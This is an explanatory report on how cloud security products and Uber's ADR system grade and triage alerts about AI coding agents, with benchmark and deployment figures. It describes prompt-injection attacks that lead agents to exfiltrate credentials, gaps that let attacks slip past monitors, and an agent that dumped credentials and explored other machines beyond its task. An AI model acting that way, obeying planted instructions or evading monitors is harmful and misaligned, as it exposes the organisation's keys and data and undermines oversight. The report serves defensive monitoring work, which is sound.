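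When an action scores high enough to require human review, the reviewer needs enough detail to judge it. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its destination and arguments, the type of data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. The reviewer should be able to allow the action, deny it, narrow it or approve it once. They also warn that people who see too many of these requests start approving them mechanically, so setting the threshold too low can weaken human review.

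## How cloud security products grade alerts about AI agents

Organisations that run agents on a cloud provider's servers often get alerts about those agents from the provider's security product. Amazon GuardDuty, Microsoft Defender for Cloud and Google's Security Command Center each attach a severity to an alert before any analyst sees it. The products use similar labels, but "High" doesn't mean the same thing in each.

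### What the levels mean

GuardDuty gives each finding a severity number from 1.0 to 10.0. According to AWS's *Severity levels of GuardDuty findings*, its security engineers set the number to reflect the potential risk to the customer. The boundaries between severity bands match those of CVSS, so an analyst could easily mistake a GuardDuty number for a CVSS score.

Security Command Center labels severity levels with words and no numbers. Google Cloud's *Finding severities* defines the levels separately for threats, vulnerabilities and errors in the product's configuration. The table uses the definitions for threats.

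| Level | GuardDuty | Security Command Center (threats) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0–10.0: a sequence of attack steps may be under way or recent | Can read, change or delete data, or run unauthorised code in existing resources |
| High | 7.0–8.9: someone is actively misusing a compromised resource | Can create computing resources, but can't reach data or run code in existing ones |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9: activity departs from the normal pattern and may indicate a compromise | Could lead to something worse, but may not involve data access or unauthorised code yet |
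| Low | 1.0–3.9: someone tried something suspicious without compromising anything | Has minimal access and can't reach data, run code or create resources |

GuardDuty's severity levels rise from Low to High as the evidence that an attacker has got in grows stronger. Critical is an exception, because AWS describes it with less certainty than High, saying that the attack "may be in progress" and that the resources are "potentially" compromised. A Critical finding differs from the lower levels because GuardDuty has linked several steps of an attack. The severity label therefore combines how far an attacker has got with how certain the detection is.

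Google defines its threat levels by what an attacker can do, which is close to impact, and the definitions don't mention confidence. But Google also calls severity a general indicator of how important it is to fix a type of finding, which is closer to priority. A fifth value, "Unspecified", means that the service that produced the finding didn't set a severity, so the customer has to assess it.

In April 2024, Microsoft's *Understand security alerts* said that an alert's severity depended on Defender's confidence in the finding or the analytic behind it, and on its confidence that the activity had malicious intent. "High" meant a high probability that an attacker had compromised the resource. Microsoft may have changed this wording since. Taken literally, the 2024 wording would give a low grade to an alert about an agent that deleted a production table by mistake, because nobody intended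 harm.

Defender's export format also has an optional confidence field, which Microsoft lists separately from severity. Like Cisco's format, Secureworks' *Detection Severity and Confidence* separates the two, scoring severity from 0.01 to 1 and confidence from 1 to 100.

### Default grades for AI alerts

GuardDuty's AI Protection plan analyses records of calls to AI models on AWS. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists three findings, all Low by default, and its *GuardDuty finding types* gives the defaults for the rest of the product. Microsoft's grades in the table come from the February 2026 version of its *Alerts for AI services*, and Google's come from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*. Microsoft's agent alerts and Google's agent detectors are in preview, so their defaults may change.

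| Product | Alert | Default severity | What an analyst still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDuty | Direct prompt injection, blocked or only detected | Low | Whether the model followed the instruction |
| GuardDuty | An identity calls a model in an unusual way | Low | Whether someone stole the identity's credentials |
| GuardDuty | Someone turns off logging of model calls | Medium | Whether an administrator meant to do it |
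| Defender | Jailbreak attempt on an agent, blocked or only detected | Medium | Whether an unblocked attempt worked |
| Defender | Credentials in a model's response | Medium | Whether they work and who received them |
| Defender | Access to an agent from the Tor network | High | Who connected and what they did |
| Defender | An AI application calls a tool in an unusual way | Low | What the tool did |
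| Security Command Center | An agent fetches an access token from a metadata server | Low | Whether the agent needed the token for its task |
| Security Command Center | An agent saves company data to an external table | High | Whether anyone approved the transfer |
| Security Command Center | An agent's identity is repeatedly denied permission | Medium | Whether the cause is an attack or a bad configuration |

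Neither AWS nor Microsoft changes the default grade according to whether a filter stopped the attack. GuardDuty raises its injection finding only when an Amazon guardrail has detected a prompt attack with high confidence. The finding is Low even if the customer has set the guardrail to report attacks without blocking them. Low is described as an attempt that compromised nothing, which may be wrong for an unblocked attack because the prompt may have reached the model. The finding has an action field that reads "BLOCKED" or "NONE", which a team could use to prioritize unblocked attempts.

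Microsoft has separate alert types for blocked and unblocked jailbreak attempts but grades both Medium. It explains that a filter may let an attempt through because of the customer's settings or because the filter had low confidence. A blocked attempt may therefore be harmless even though it is almost certainly real, while an unblocked one may be dangerous even though the filter was unsure it was real.

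These alerts also cover only some injections. AWS's finding and Microsoft's jailbreak alerts concern direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model. In the invented coding session, the attacker planted the instruction in a web page. Microsoft has a High-severity alert for ASCII smuggling, which uses invisible characters and often appears in planted text, but the planted paragraph in that session was ordinary visible text.

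Google's default severities seem inconsistent with its definitions. The overview lists 14 detectors that use audit and agent logs to find suspicious behaviour by agents. By default, nine are Low, one is Medium, three are High, and one varies. None is Critical, although Google defines a threat that can access data as Critical, and several of these detectors find agents moving data out of the organisation.

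Similar actions also get different grades. The finding is High if an agent copies data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, to an external table, but Low if it extracts the data to a storage bucket outside the organisation. Exporting a Cloud SQL database to an outside bucket is graded High. Google doesn't explain the difference, though it may have found that BigQuery extractions are usually legitimate.

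The detector with a variable grade covers an agent's identity looking up its own roles and permissions. Google grades the lookup Low if it was authorised and High if it was not. An unauthorised lookup presumably reveals less, so the higher grade makes sense as a measure of suspicion but not of impact.

Google also has more than 30 runtime detectors for agents, which look for activity such as reverse shells (connections that let an outsider run commands) and attempts to escape the agent's container. The overview gives no default severities for them. Some of what they detect is ordinary for a coding agent, such as launching a compiler, searching for credentials and deleting many files. The process that collects the evidence can take up to a minute to start, so it could miss an attack at the beginning of a session. If Google's analysis finds no incident, the service discards what it collected,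 so an analyst who later becomes suspicious would need another source of telemetry.

A finding's severity may not determine which findings to investigate first. Google Cloud advises customers to investigate every finding in its threat class immediately, whatever its severity label, so a team that can't do that has to decide the order itself.

A product can also display a grade that differs from its published default. AWS lists cost harvesting, in which an attacker runs up a customer's model bill, as Low. When the Japanese consultancy Classmethod generated a sample finding of this type, its severity was 5.0, which is Medium (*Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた*). Sample data may not match real findings, but a team writing rules for GuardDuty should check the severity number in each finding instead of relying on the published default.

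### Two alerts that mislead when read as impact

Suppose Defender simultaneously raises a High alert for access to an agent through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, and a Medium alert for credentials in a model's response. An analyst who reads the labels as measures of impact would expect more damage from the Tor connection and open that alert first.

Microsoft acknowledges in its description of the Tor alert that Tor has legitimate uses. Microsoft also warns that leaked or stolen credentials "can have severe consequences". The grades are easier to understand as measures of confidence that a threat is real. Attackers often use Tor, whereas a string in a response that looks like a password may be a made-up example from a manual.

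Sorting alerts by confidence can put less serious ones first. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the Tor alerts are real attacks that each cost the company $1,000 in model usage, and that 20% of the credential alerts involve a working key whose theft would cost $100,000. The average expected loss is then $600 for a Tor alert and $20,000 for a credential alert. Sorting by confidence puts the Tor alert first, even though the credential alert's expected loss is more than 30 times as large.

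Treating every Microsoft label as a measure of confidence would also cause mistakes. Defender has a Medium alert for requests with a suspicious user agent, the text a program uses to identify itself to a server. Microsoft writes in the alert's description that the customer's resources "were likely compromised", which would fit its 2024 definition of High.

The problem gets worse when a team puts alerts from several products in one queue. AWS grades calls to a customer's account through Tor as Medium, but Defender would grade similar behaviour higher, so an alert's rank would depend on which product reported it. A team could avoid this by keeping each vendor's label and adding its own ratings for impact and confidence.

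The vendors' documentation describes which events trigger an alert and which severity label it gets. It gives no detection rates or false alarm rates for these alert types, so a customer can't work out what share of "High" alerts are true. A team could estimate that share by recording its analysts' verdicts on each type for a few months, or plant known attacks to count how many the product catches.

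### Joining findings into an attack

All three products can combine findings. GuardDuty and Defender group events that have already happened, while Google uses simulations to look for routes that an attacker could take.

AWS calls GuardDuty's combined findings attack sequences. It lists five types, all Critical by default. The one for compromised data in S3, Amazon's file storage, combines records of changes to the account with records of access to stored files. GuardDuty grades unusual exploration of an account as Low, unusual attempts to obtain credentials as Medium and unusual data theft as High when it reports each one separately.

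AWS does not list AI Protection as a data source for any of the five sequences. If an attacker used a prompt injection to steal a key and then used the key to copy files, GuardDuty might report the later steps as a Critical sequence and the injection as a separate Low finding. An analyst would have to connect the two to learn how the attack began.

In Defender, the combined finding is an incident, which Microsoft's *Incidents* defines as a set of related alerts that share something, such as a resource, an IP address or a user, or that fit a known pattern of attack steps. Grouping alerts by identity can be unreliable for agents. If 50 coding agents work under one service account, grouping by account could merge unrelated sessions into one apparent attack. Grouping by identity could also split one attack across several incidents if an agent uses a different identity for each tool. Grouping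 by session identifier would avoid both errors, provided every tool records the identifier.

An alert can appear both in an incident and by itself, so a team that adds its incident and alert counts together will overestimate its workload. To reduce alert fatigue, Microsoft doesn't pass Defender for Cloud's informational alerts to the Defender portal, where analysts work on incidents. Analysts using the portal therefore don't see the evidence in an alert if it is graded informational.

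Google instead simulates attacks on the customer's systems and uses the results to give findings an attack exposure score. The score depends partly on which resources a finding affects and how hard it would be for an attacker to get from a possible entry point to a resource the customer has designated as valuable. Google also reports "chokepoints", where several high-risk paths meet.

Google Cloud recommends sorting findings by exposure score before severity, because findings of the same type usually have the same default severity, while the score is specific to each case. But only vulnerabilities and misconfigurations can have an exposure score. A finding that an agent is copying data has only a severity label, even if Google has already calculated how exposed that data is.

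Datadog's risk team has built a system that joins a wider range of evidence. Verga, in *From signals to systemic risk*, illustrates it with three findings:

- an application that is open to the public has a known vulnerability;
- a workload, meaning a running program or service, has more privileges than it needs;
- a production data store contains sensitive data.

Each of the three problems might not get the highest priority alone. Together they become urgent if an attacker who exploits the application can get into the workload and, from there, reach the data store. Verga calls this chain a risk path. If the workload can't reach the data store, the path doesn't exist, though the workload's excess privileges are still worth removing.

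Datadog finds the paths with fixed rules. Its software maps the relationships between systems and looks for combinations that match known patterns of risk. AI agents then collect evidence for and against each path and assess factors such as existing controls, business importance and blast radius. Security staff check the agents' work and decide what to do. This check matters because language models tend to overstate severity, as Feng and colleagues found with bug reports. Verga doesn't report how many paths the system has found or how many were real.

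The same method could apply to an agent instead of the workload. A customer service agent might accept messages from the public, have permission to query every customer's records, and connect to a database of payment details. Removing its access to other customers' records would break the attack path, even if the agent remained just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

Each step added to a possible attack path makes the path less likely to succeed, even when that step leads to something more valuable. If a path has three steps and an attacker who reaches each one has an even chance of completing it, the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. Each additional observed sign, by contrast, can make an attack more likely to be real, as the base-rate example showed. A team should therefore raise its estimate of the impact when it discovers a path, but raise its confidence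 that an attack is happening only when it sees someone using the path.

### Inventories and runtime evidence

For a path to work, its flaws must also be exploitable in practice. Many companies identify flaws by matching an inventory of their software's components against lists of known vulnerabilities. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, argues that this method frequently overestimates risk, because a vulnerable library may be installed but never used, or a sandbox may prevent the action an attacker needs. The paper cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product.

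Agents make inventories harder to interpret because their behaviour also depends on prompts, models, memory and tools. Radanliev and colleagues therefore use an extended inventory that includes AI components. Their system records the agent's runtime environment, observes which components become active, and checks which execution policies are in force. It uses this evidence to produce a signed statement about whether each flaw is exploitable. Others can replay the recorded conditions to check the result.

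The researchers tested the system on about 10,000 component entries in synthetic agent workloads, which ranged from 50 to 5,000 components.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision | 96% |
| Share of exploitable flaws found (recall) | 92% |
| Reduction in false positives compared with inventory matching alone | Up to 42% |
| AI-specific cases in which the extended inventory changed the verdict | 31% |

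Radanliev and colleagues present these results as evidence that the method is feasible, not as a measure of its accuracy in real deployments. As with any detector, the figures depend on the mix of flaws. If 95 of every 100 inventory matches were harmless, cutting false positives by 42% would still leave about 55. Even if the system kept all 5 true matches, its precision would be only about 8%.

Runtime evidence is a stronger reason to raise a flaw's priority than to lower it. If telemetry shows an agent loading a vulnerable component and passing it text from the internet, a team has good reason to raise the flaw's priority. If the component has been idle for a month, the flaw can probably wait, but the agent chooses its tools as it works, so an unusual request could still activate the component. A policy that prevents the agent from calling the component is a better reason to lower the priority,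 as long as someone reviews the decision whenever the policy or the agent's tools change.

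## A company's agent detection system and what its analysts found

The ride-hailing company Uber monitors the coding agents its employees use, and it has published what its analysts decided about the resulting alerts. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) describes the monitoring system, called ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response). By then Uber had run the system on employees' MacBooks for more than ten months. It covered three coding agents (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) on more than 7,200 computers and processed over 10,000 sessions a day.

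Uber's first recorded agent session dates from 15 December 2024, and daily volume passed 100 on 10 April 2025 and 10,000 on 28 October. *ADR*, the slides for a conference talk by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports more than 200,000 sessions a day in 2026, on about 30,000 laptops and remote development machines. According to State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026), Uber's chief technology officer put the figure at more than 50,000 a day when the company released the detection system's code. The two counts may cover different sets of agents. The analysts' verdicts come from the earlier, smaller deployment described in the paper.

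### How ADR rebuilds a session

ADR's sensor is a small program on each computer. It reads the logs and databases where coding agents already store their activity, and matches related entries to rebuild each session in order. The rebuilt session includes the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The sensor also records the computer's installed packages and the tool servers available to the agent. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

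Conventional endpoint security software records files and network connections but not the request that led to them. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. If the agent then reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and makes a web request, an analyst can see from the prompt that neither step was part of the task. In the invented coding session, an analyst could similarly compare the request to fix a build with the command that posted the cloud key.

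A gateway such as ClawSentry checks each call before it runs. Li and colleagues decided against relying on one because it would require changes to the agent programs, would not work with streamed responses, and would miss much of the context. Their sensor instead runs once an hour, for 0.182 seconds on average, so an attacker could have a stolen key for most of an hour before ADR records the theft. The sensor also depends on files that the agent writes under the user's account, and an attacker who controls the agent might be able to alter them before the next run.

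The documentation for Uber's *ADR Sensor* shows that a rebuilt session has fields for the username, computer, model, project folder, messages and tool calls, but none for severity or the user's job. From this record alone, a detector can't distinguish an accountant from a penetration tester, who is employed to attack the company's systems and report weaknesses.

### From the sensor to a human reviewer

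Two language models review the sessions before a person does. In the published tests, GPT-4o did the first review and Claude Sonnet 4 did the second.

Tier 1 screens every event with a short, fixed prompt. It looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests involving credentials or permissions, changes of role or privilege, and risky combinations of harmless-looking steps. It closes only clearly harmless events and passes the rest to Tier 2.

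Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 flags. It can read a tool's source code to find out what the tool really does, look up known attack techniques, and check whether an action broke company policy. It chooses among these steps case by case, so a simple file read may need only the policy check.

| | Tasks that ended at Tier 1 | Tasks that went on to Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark tasks | 40.7% | 59.3% |
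| Average cost | $0.017 | $0.029 |
| Average time | 2.3 seconds | 29.7 seconds |

The average cost per task was $0.024, which would come to $4,800 a day for 200,000 sessions. Real sessions might cost less if Tier 1 closes more of them, since ordinary work contains far fewer attacks than a benchmark does.

The two tiers send some sessions, which Li and colleagues call alerts, to a queue where analysts label each one. Operators adjust the workload mainly by changing how readily Tier 1 escalates, and Uber chose a setting that favours few false alarms over catching every attack. The paper does not give the exact rule for queuing a session or the number of sessions queued.

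ADR, as Li and colleagues describe it, does not assign severity grades. They call the credential exposures "high-severity" but don't define the term or name any other level. The closest thing to a severity score is in the Explorer, a separate program that invents attacks to test the detector before deployment. It runs variants of known attacks in a sandbox and scores each one:

*F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*^*α*

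Here *ε* is how far the attack gets, *σ* is how harmless it looks, and *τ* is how much damage it could do. Uber set *α* to 1.2, so doubling the potential damage multiplies the score by about 2.3, while doubling *ε* or *σ* only doubles it. The Explorer keeps the highest-scoring variants, mutates them and tests them again, and the most useful discoveries become guidance for Tier 2. The formula works for choosing test attacks but would be a poor way to grade findings, because a well-disguised theft would score higher than an obvious theft of the same data.

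### ADR-Bench

Uber's team built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones. They adapted some tasks from existing benchmarks, used GPT-4 to write additional harmless ones, and based attacks on public incidents and the company's threat intelligence. The tasks use 133 MCP servers with 729 tools and average 28.5 tool calls. The malicious tasks cover 17 techniques and include breaches of company policy that are not otherwise malicious.

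Li and colleagues compared ADR with three other detectors. Meta's LlamaFirewall classifies prompts with a small model and a set of rules. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check an agent's behaviour against 47 security policies. ALRPHFS compares the behaviour with 301 attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a stronger model.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Precision | Cost per task |
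|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 100% | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 33% | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 23% | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 17% | $0.459 |

ADR did much better than the other detectors, but the comparison favored it. The same team built ADR and the benchmark, and ADR could consult source code and policies that the other detectors were not designed to use. The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, a public prompt injection benchmark, where ADR caught all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS caught 32, each with 3 false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. Other teams can rerun the comparison because the repository for Uber's *ADR* contains the benchmark, sensor and detector, though not the Explorer or the component that blocks actions.

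State of AI points out that Uber's announcement emphasised that ADR raised no false alarms but left out the share of attacks it caught, which was 67%. ADR caught all 9 attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, 13 of 19 that gained initial access or ran malicious code, and 5 of 9 that manipulated data or the agent's reasoning, but only 1 of 5 that abused permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the weakness matters for grading because an agent's permissions determine its blast radius.

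Tier 1 also missed some attacks. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent every task to Tier 2, the share of attacks caught rose from 67% to about 80%, with two false alarms, and the cost rose by 29%. Although they designed Tier 1 to escalate anything doubtful, it apparently closed about one in six of the attacks that Tier 2 could have caught. Removing Tier 2's access to source code reduced the share caught to 57%, while removing the policy check made almost no difference.

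### What the analysts decided

| Analysts' verdict | Share of alerts | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 34% | Exposed credentials |
| True positive, non-malicious | 17% | Uber's own security testing |
| False positive | 49% | Complex but harmless sessions, such as analysis of large codebases |

ADR's precision in deployment was 34% or 51%, depending on whether the tests count as correct detections. Li and colleagues give the percentages but not the number of alerts used to calculate them. With 100 alerts, the margin of error on the 34% would be about 9 percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3.

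The difference between the first two verdicts is that the company had authorised the security tests. The word "non-malicious" does not quite describe this, since most of the credential exposures can't have been malicious either. Li and colleagues say that people had shared the credentials inadvertently.

### Exposed credentials

ADR found that hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, had left the company's network. Hu and colleagues call this the most common issue and say that long-lived credentials, which work for months or years unless someone revokes them, had gone to AI vendors, model providers and MCP servers.

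Leaks like these don't require an attacker. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 520 skills with 1,708 security issues. About nine in ten of the leaked credentials could be exploited immediately. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. While looking for a bug, a developer adds a line that prints a key, and the agent program then feeds the printed text into the model's context. If an outside company runs the model, the key goes to that company. The study covered skills in general, so it doesn't show how many of Uber's leaks happened this way.

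The agents themselves can't be relied on to prevent leaks. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), every model tested disclosed credentials to destinations that should not have received them. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 31.2% of cases when a user directed it to log in. When it worked autonomously, the rate fell to 1.8%, but the share of legitimate requests it refused rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

Uber's security team had the owners of the exposed credentials replace them. But there were more credential alerts than analysts could review, and by the time an alert appeared, the credential had often already left the company. The team therefore added a check that runs on the employee's computer and blocks prompts that appear to contain a secret before they go to Cursor or Claude Code.

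The check looks for text in known key formats and for strings with high entropy, without using a language model. Entropy measures how unpredictable a string's characters are. A string of one repeated letter has zero bits of entropy per character, while a string that uses 16 characters equally often has four. Keys tend to have high entropy, but so do harmless strings such as file checksums.

Of the 212 distinct strings that the check identified as credentials, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. A trade press article, *It’s 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, reports that Uber blocked 97.2% of the secrets that were about to leave its laptops. That would be a much stronger result, and calculating it would require knowing how many secrets the check had missed.

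The precision is high because keys have recognisable formats. Li and colleagues say that such simple checks fail when a detector has to understand what a tool does or why an agent is using it. A team can therefore use fixed rules for most leaked keys and reserve language models and analysts for cases that need judgement.

Grading these leaks is harder than detecting them. To decide which key to revoke first, a team needs to know whether each key still works, what it unlocks, and who received it. Labelling hundreds of exposures "high-severity" doesn't help with that decision. A key sent to a contracted model provider is a smaller problem than the same key on a public website. Software could look up much of this information before an analyst opens the alert.

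The published scales are little help in grading an incident where an employee pastes a production key into a prompt by mistake. FAST does not account for what an unused key unlocks, and Microsoft's table and AIVSS assume there is an attacker.

### Authorised testing as its own class of alert

Security testers deliberately behave like attackers, so a detector that flags them is working properly. At Uber, alerts about testers made up most of the 17% that analysts labelled true but non-malicious. The true but non-malicious alerts were a third of all accurate alerts.

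Other systems already have a class for suspicious but harmless activity. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* include the "benign true positive", which covers penetration tests and other authorised actions. Tenzir lists "Test" among the OCSF verdicts for incidents, and lmodel shows that the equivalent verdict for a piece of evidence also covers "other sanctioned behavior(s)".

A separate class for tests keeps a team from misreading its detector's results. If analysts recorded the tests as false positives, engineers might weaken rules that had worked correctly. Managers would overestimate how many real threats the company had faced if the tests were recorded as ordinary true positives.

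Authorisation should change the verdict and usually the priority, but not the severity, because the tester's commands would do the same damage if an intruder ran them. A team should be careful about suppressing these alerts for the same reason. Microsoft advises analysts that they can generally ignore alerts from expected activity, but should still expect the same alerts from real attackers. An exemption is safest if it covers one test on named machines for a fixed period. If it covers everything a tester does, an attacker who takes over the tester's account gets the exemption too.

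Li and colleagues conclude that ADR needs to model who its users are and what they intend. The sensor's record already includes a username, which a team could check against a staff directory and a schedule of approved tests. Approvals within the session are weaker evidence, because Hu and colleagues found that some employees approve more than 50 actions per session and that many run agents without a sandbox in "YOLO mode", which skips approval requests.

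In a related study, *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) also found that behaviour alone was not enough to identify unapproved agents on a Windows computer. Two rules based on behaviour wrongly flagged every ordinary program that started processes and opened connections as an agent does. A detector that also checked which outside service each program was contacting flagged none of them. The test covered only 24 programs on one workstation, and it assessed whether a program was an agent, not whether it was doing harm. But security testing poses the same difficulty, because a test and an attack can consist of identical actions.

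Some findings don't fit any of Uber's three verdicts. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't log in because a certificate had expired. It dumped credentials, set off the company's endpoint security alerts, found SSH keys and began exploring other development machines, when it should have asked the user to log in again. The finding is true, and nobody acted maliciously, so an analyst might label it "true positive, non-malicious". That would group it with the penetration tests, even though nobody had authorised the agent's actions and someone needed to respond. A team would do better to record separately whether the finding was true, whether anyone authorised the activity, and whether an attacker was involved.

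### Rare attacks and long sessions

Li and colleagues report that attacks in production were "exceedingly rare", apart from the theft or leakage of secrets and data. In their later slides, Hu and colleagues call prompt injection "surprisingly rare" and recommend no action on it at present. They describe supply chain attacks as "not rare" and increasing, and mention skills that collected unnecessary information from developers' machines.

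These statements cover only the attacks that Uber noticed. ADR's results on AgentDojo suggest that it would detect familiar kinds of prompt injection, but it could have missed less familiar ones. Coding agents inside one company may also encounter fewer planted instructions than agents that read messages from the public.

An attack's rarity is a reason to lower confidence in an alert, but not the alert's severity. A rule for a rare attack may produce only false alarms for months, and analysts may get used to closing its alerts without much thought. A team can't measure such a rule's precision from three or four alerts a year, so it has to test the rule with simulated attacks.

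The false positives came largely from complex sessions. An agent analysing a large codebase may legitimately open configuration files, read test passwords and run unfamiliar commands. Each extra step adds another chance that the detector will flag harmless work that resembles an attack, as in the earlier calculation for a monitor that judges every tool call separately.

Real attacks are also harder to detect in longer sessions. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark that measures how early detectors notice a rogue agent, a language model judge scored 0.71 on sessions of 3 to 8 steps but 0.47 on sessions of 15 to 20. More context helped only up to a point, as the judge scored 0.59 when it could see the five preceding steps and 0.55 when it could see the whole history. ADR-Bench's sessions are long by this measure, averaging 28.5 tool calls.

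A long session should therefore make a team less sure of the detector's verdict, whether the detector flagged the session or closed it. The session's length should not raise the severity, which depends on the worst thing the agent did or could have done. For example, the agent that gave away the cloud key did so in a coding session of only a few steps. Comparing each session with others of the same type, as RATION does, would also help distinguish unusual activity from a large amount of ordinary activity.

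Session length affects priority because long sessions take longer to review. If one alert takes 40 minutes to check and others of similar severity and confidence take 5, an analyst could clear eight of the others in the same time. Marking the suspicious steps in an alert would shorten the review of a long session, if the detector picked the right steps.

### Why the benchmark and deployment figures can't be compared

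ADR's precision was 100% on its benchmark and 34% or 51% in deployment. The two results depend on different labels and different mixes of sessions, so the gap doesn't show that the detector performed worse in real use.

Each benchmark task had a fixed label before the test began, and a false positive was a harmless task that ADR classified as malicious. In deployment, analysts assigned the labels afterwards. Li and colleagues say many of the deployment's false positives were cautious escalations of complex sessions, which analysts then found harmless.

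Attacks also made up 13.9% of the benchmark's tasks, far more than in ordinary work, and precision depends strongly on that share, as the base-rate calculation shows. The same false alarm rate could produce both of ADR's results. If ADR raised a false alarm on one harmless session in 1,000, it would have a 77% chance of raising none on 260 harmless tasks. At 10,000 sessions a day, it would raise about 10 false alerts daily. If those were 49% of the queue, the rest would be about seven true positives and three or four non-malicious ones.

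The benchmark also covers different kinds of harm from those found in deployment. The most frequent true positive in deployment was the accidental sharing of a credential, and none of the benchmark's 17 techniques is simply that. A detector could therefore improve its benchmark score without getting better at finding the problem analysts see most.

A false alarm rate measured on one set of harmless sessions may not hold for another. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for data theft through an agent's memory. The first version of the study measured false alarms on sessions in which an attack had failed. A follow-up planned 4,160 ordinary sessions across 13 models, in which agents recalled facts such as project deadlines and wrote e-mails to their team. The detector flagged every one of these sessions in which the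 agent recalled something before sending a message. A theft follows the same steps and differs only in the recipient's address, which the detector didn't examine.

### What the queue can't show about missed attacks

The analysts' verdicts cover only the sessions that ADR escalated, so their percentages don't measure how many real problems it missed. Suppose 34 of 100 alerts are true positives. ADR has caught every real problem if the sessions it closed contain none, but only about 9% if those sessions contain 340.

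The benchmark's 67% can't fill this gap because it is an average over a mix of attacks that Uber's team chose. If real attackers mainly abused an agent's permissions, ADR might catch closer to one in five, as it did for that type of attack in the benchmark.

Uber also staged attacks on its own systems. In one, the attacker added a custom shell tool to an assistant and persuaded the agent to download and run a script by describing it as a sandbox test. In another, modelled on a published attack called AgentFlayer, a malicious e-mail automatically created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When a user's Cursor agent read the ticket, it collected credentials from local files and sent them out, much as in the invented coding session. ADR detected both attacks and linked several stages of the second. This shows that ADR can follow such a chain of events, but two exercises are too few to establish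 how often it would.

To estimate the number of misses, analysts could read a random sample of the sessions that ADR closed. The sample would have to be large, because if one closed session in 10,000 contained a real problem, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Analysts would probably find more by concentrating on sessions that Tier 1 flagged and Tier 2 then closed. They would still need to sample some of the sessions that Tier 1 closed, since the benchmark suggests that Tier 1 also misses attacks, and they would have to weight the results by the number of sessions in each group.

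## Language models as first reviewers of security alerts

A language model can review security alerts first and escalate only those it doesn't close, as the two automatic tiers of Uber's ADR do with agent sessions. Most tests of this idea use ordinary security alerts about logins, cloud accounts and web servers. Teams had more of these alerts than they could read long before they had agents to monitor.

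### How many alerts a team receives

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, USENIX Security 2022) is a qualitative interview study of how SOC analysts see their alarms, so the figure in its title is not a measured rate. In 2024, Yang and colleagues published a paper measuring network alerts in a SOC. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for volumes of tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction were confirmed compromises.

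Most organisations get far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2025 survey by the vendor Prophet Security to put the median at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest environments near 1,000. Other reports it cites range from a few hundred to well over 10,000. No standard benchmark exists, and the count depends on both a team's size and how it tunes its detectors.

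Casoria and colleagues needed these volumes to model the economics of language models in SOCs. They also estimated how alerts divide by severity and how long each takes, based on their own experience and a review by senior practitioners. They left out critical incidents, which they assumed would go to a separate team.

| Severity | Share of alerts | Share that are real | First look | Full handling |
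|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 15% | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Medium | 13% | 50% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| High | 2% | 75% | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |

If people took a first look at every alert and fully handled only the real ones, the median organisation would need about 10 hours of work a day, and one with 1,000 alerts would need about 100. Skipping the low-severity alerts would save more than 60% of the first-look time, but by these estimates it would also miss about 61% of the real incidents, because there are so many low-severity alerts.

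When analysts can't read every alert, they investigate some and leave the rest. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) write in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* that this leads to staff turnover and a greater chance of missing a real incident. Teams also use scripts to look up addresses and close routine cases before a person sees them.

In a 14-month study reported in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC. They found that analysts spent much of each shift fetching information by copying values from one system to another, and only a small part of the time judging whether an alert was a real intrusion. A language model would therefore save work even if it only gathered the evidence. In the tests below, the model also judges the alert.

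### Replayed cloud incidents

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an investigation agent that their own team had developed at Amazon Web Services. They took 129 anonymised patterns from internal incident records and replayed them in test cloud accounts. A language model then varied details such as resource names, regions and attack techniques, producing 794 cases. Security engineers reviewed the cases and recorded the correct verdict for each and the facts a thorough investigation should uncover.

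| Type of case | Real incidents recognised | False alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force login | 99.3% of 135 | 61.0% of 59 |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% of 186 | 76.8% of 112 |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% of 100 | 82.7% of 75 |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% of 54 | 47.8% of 73 |
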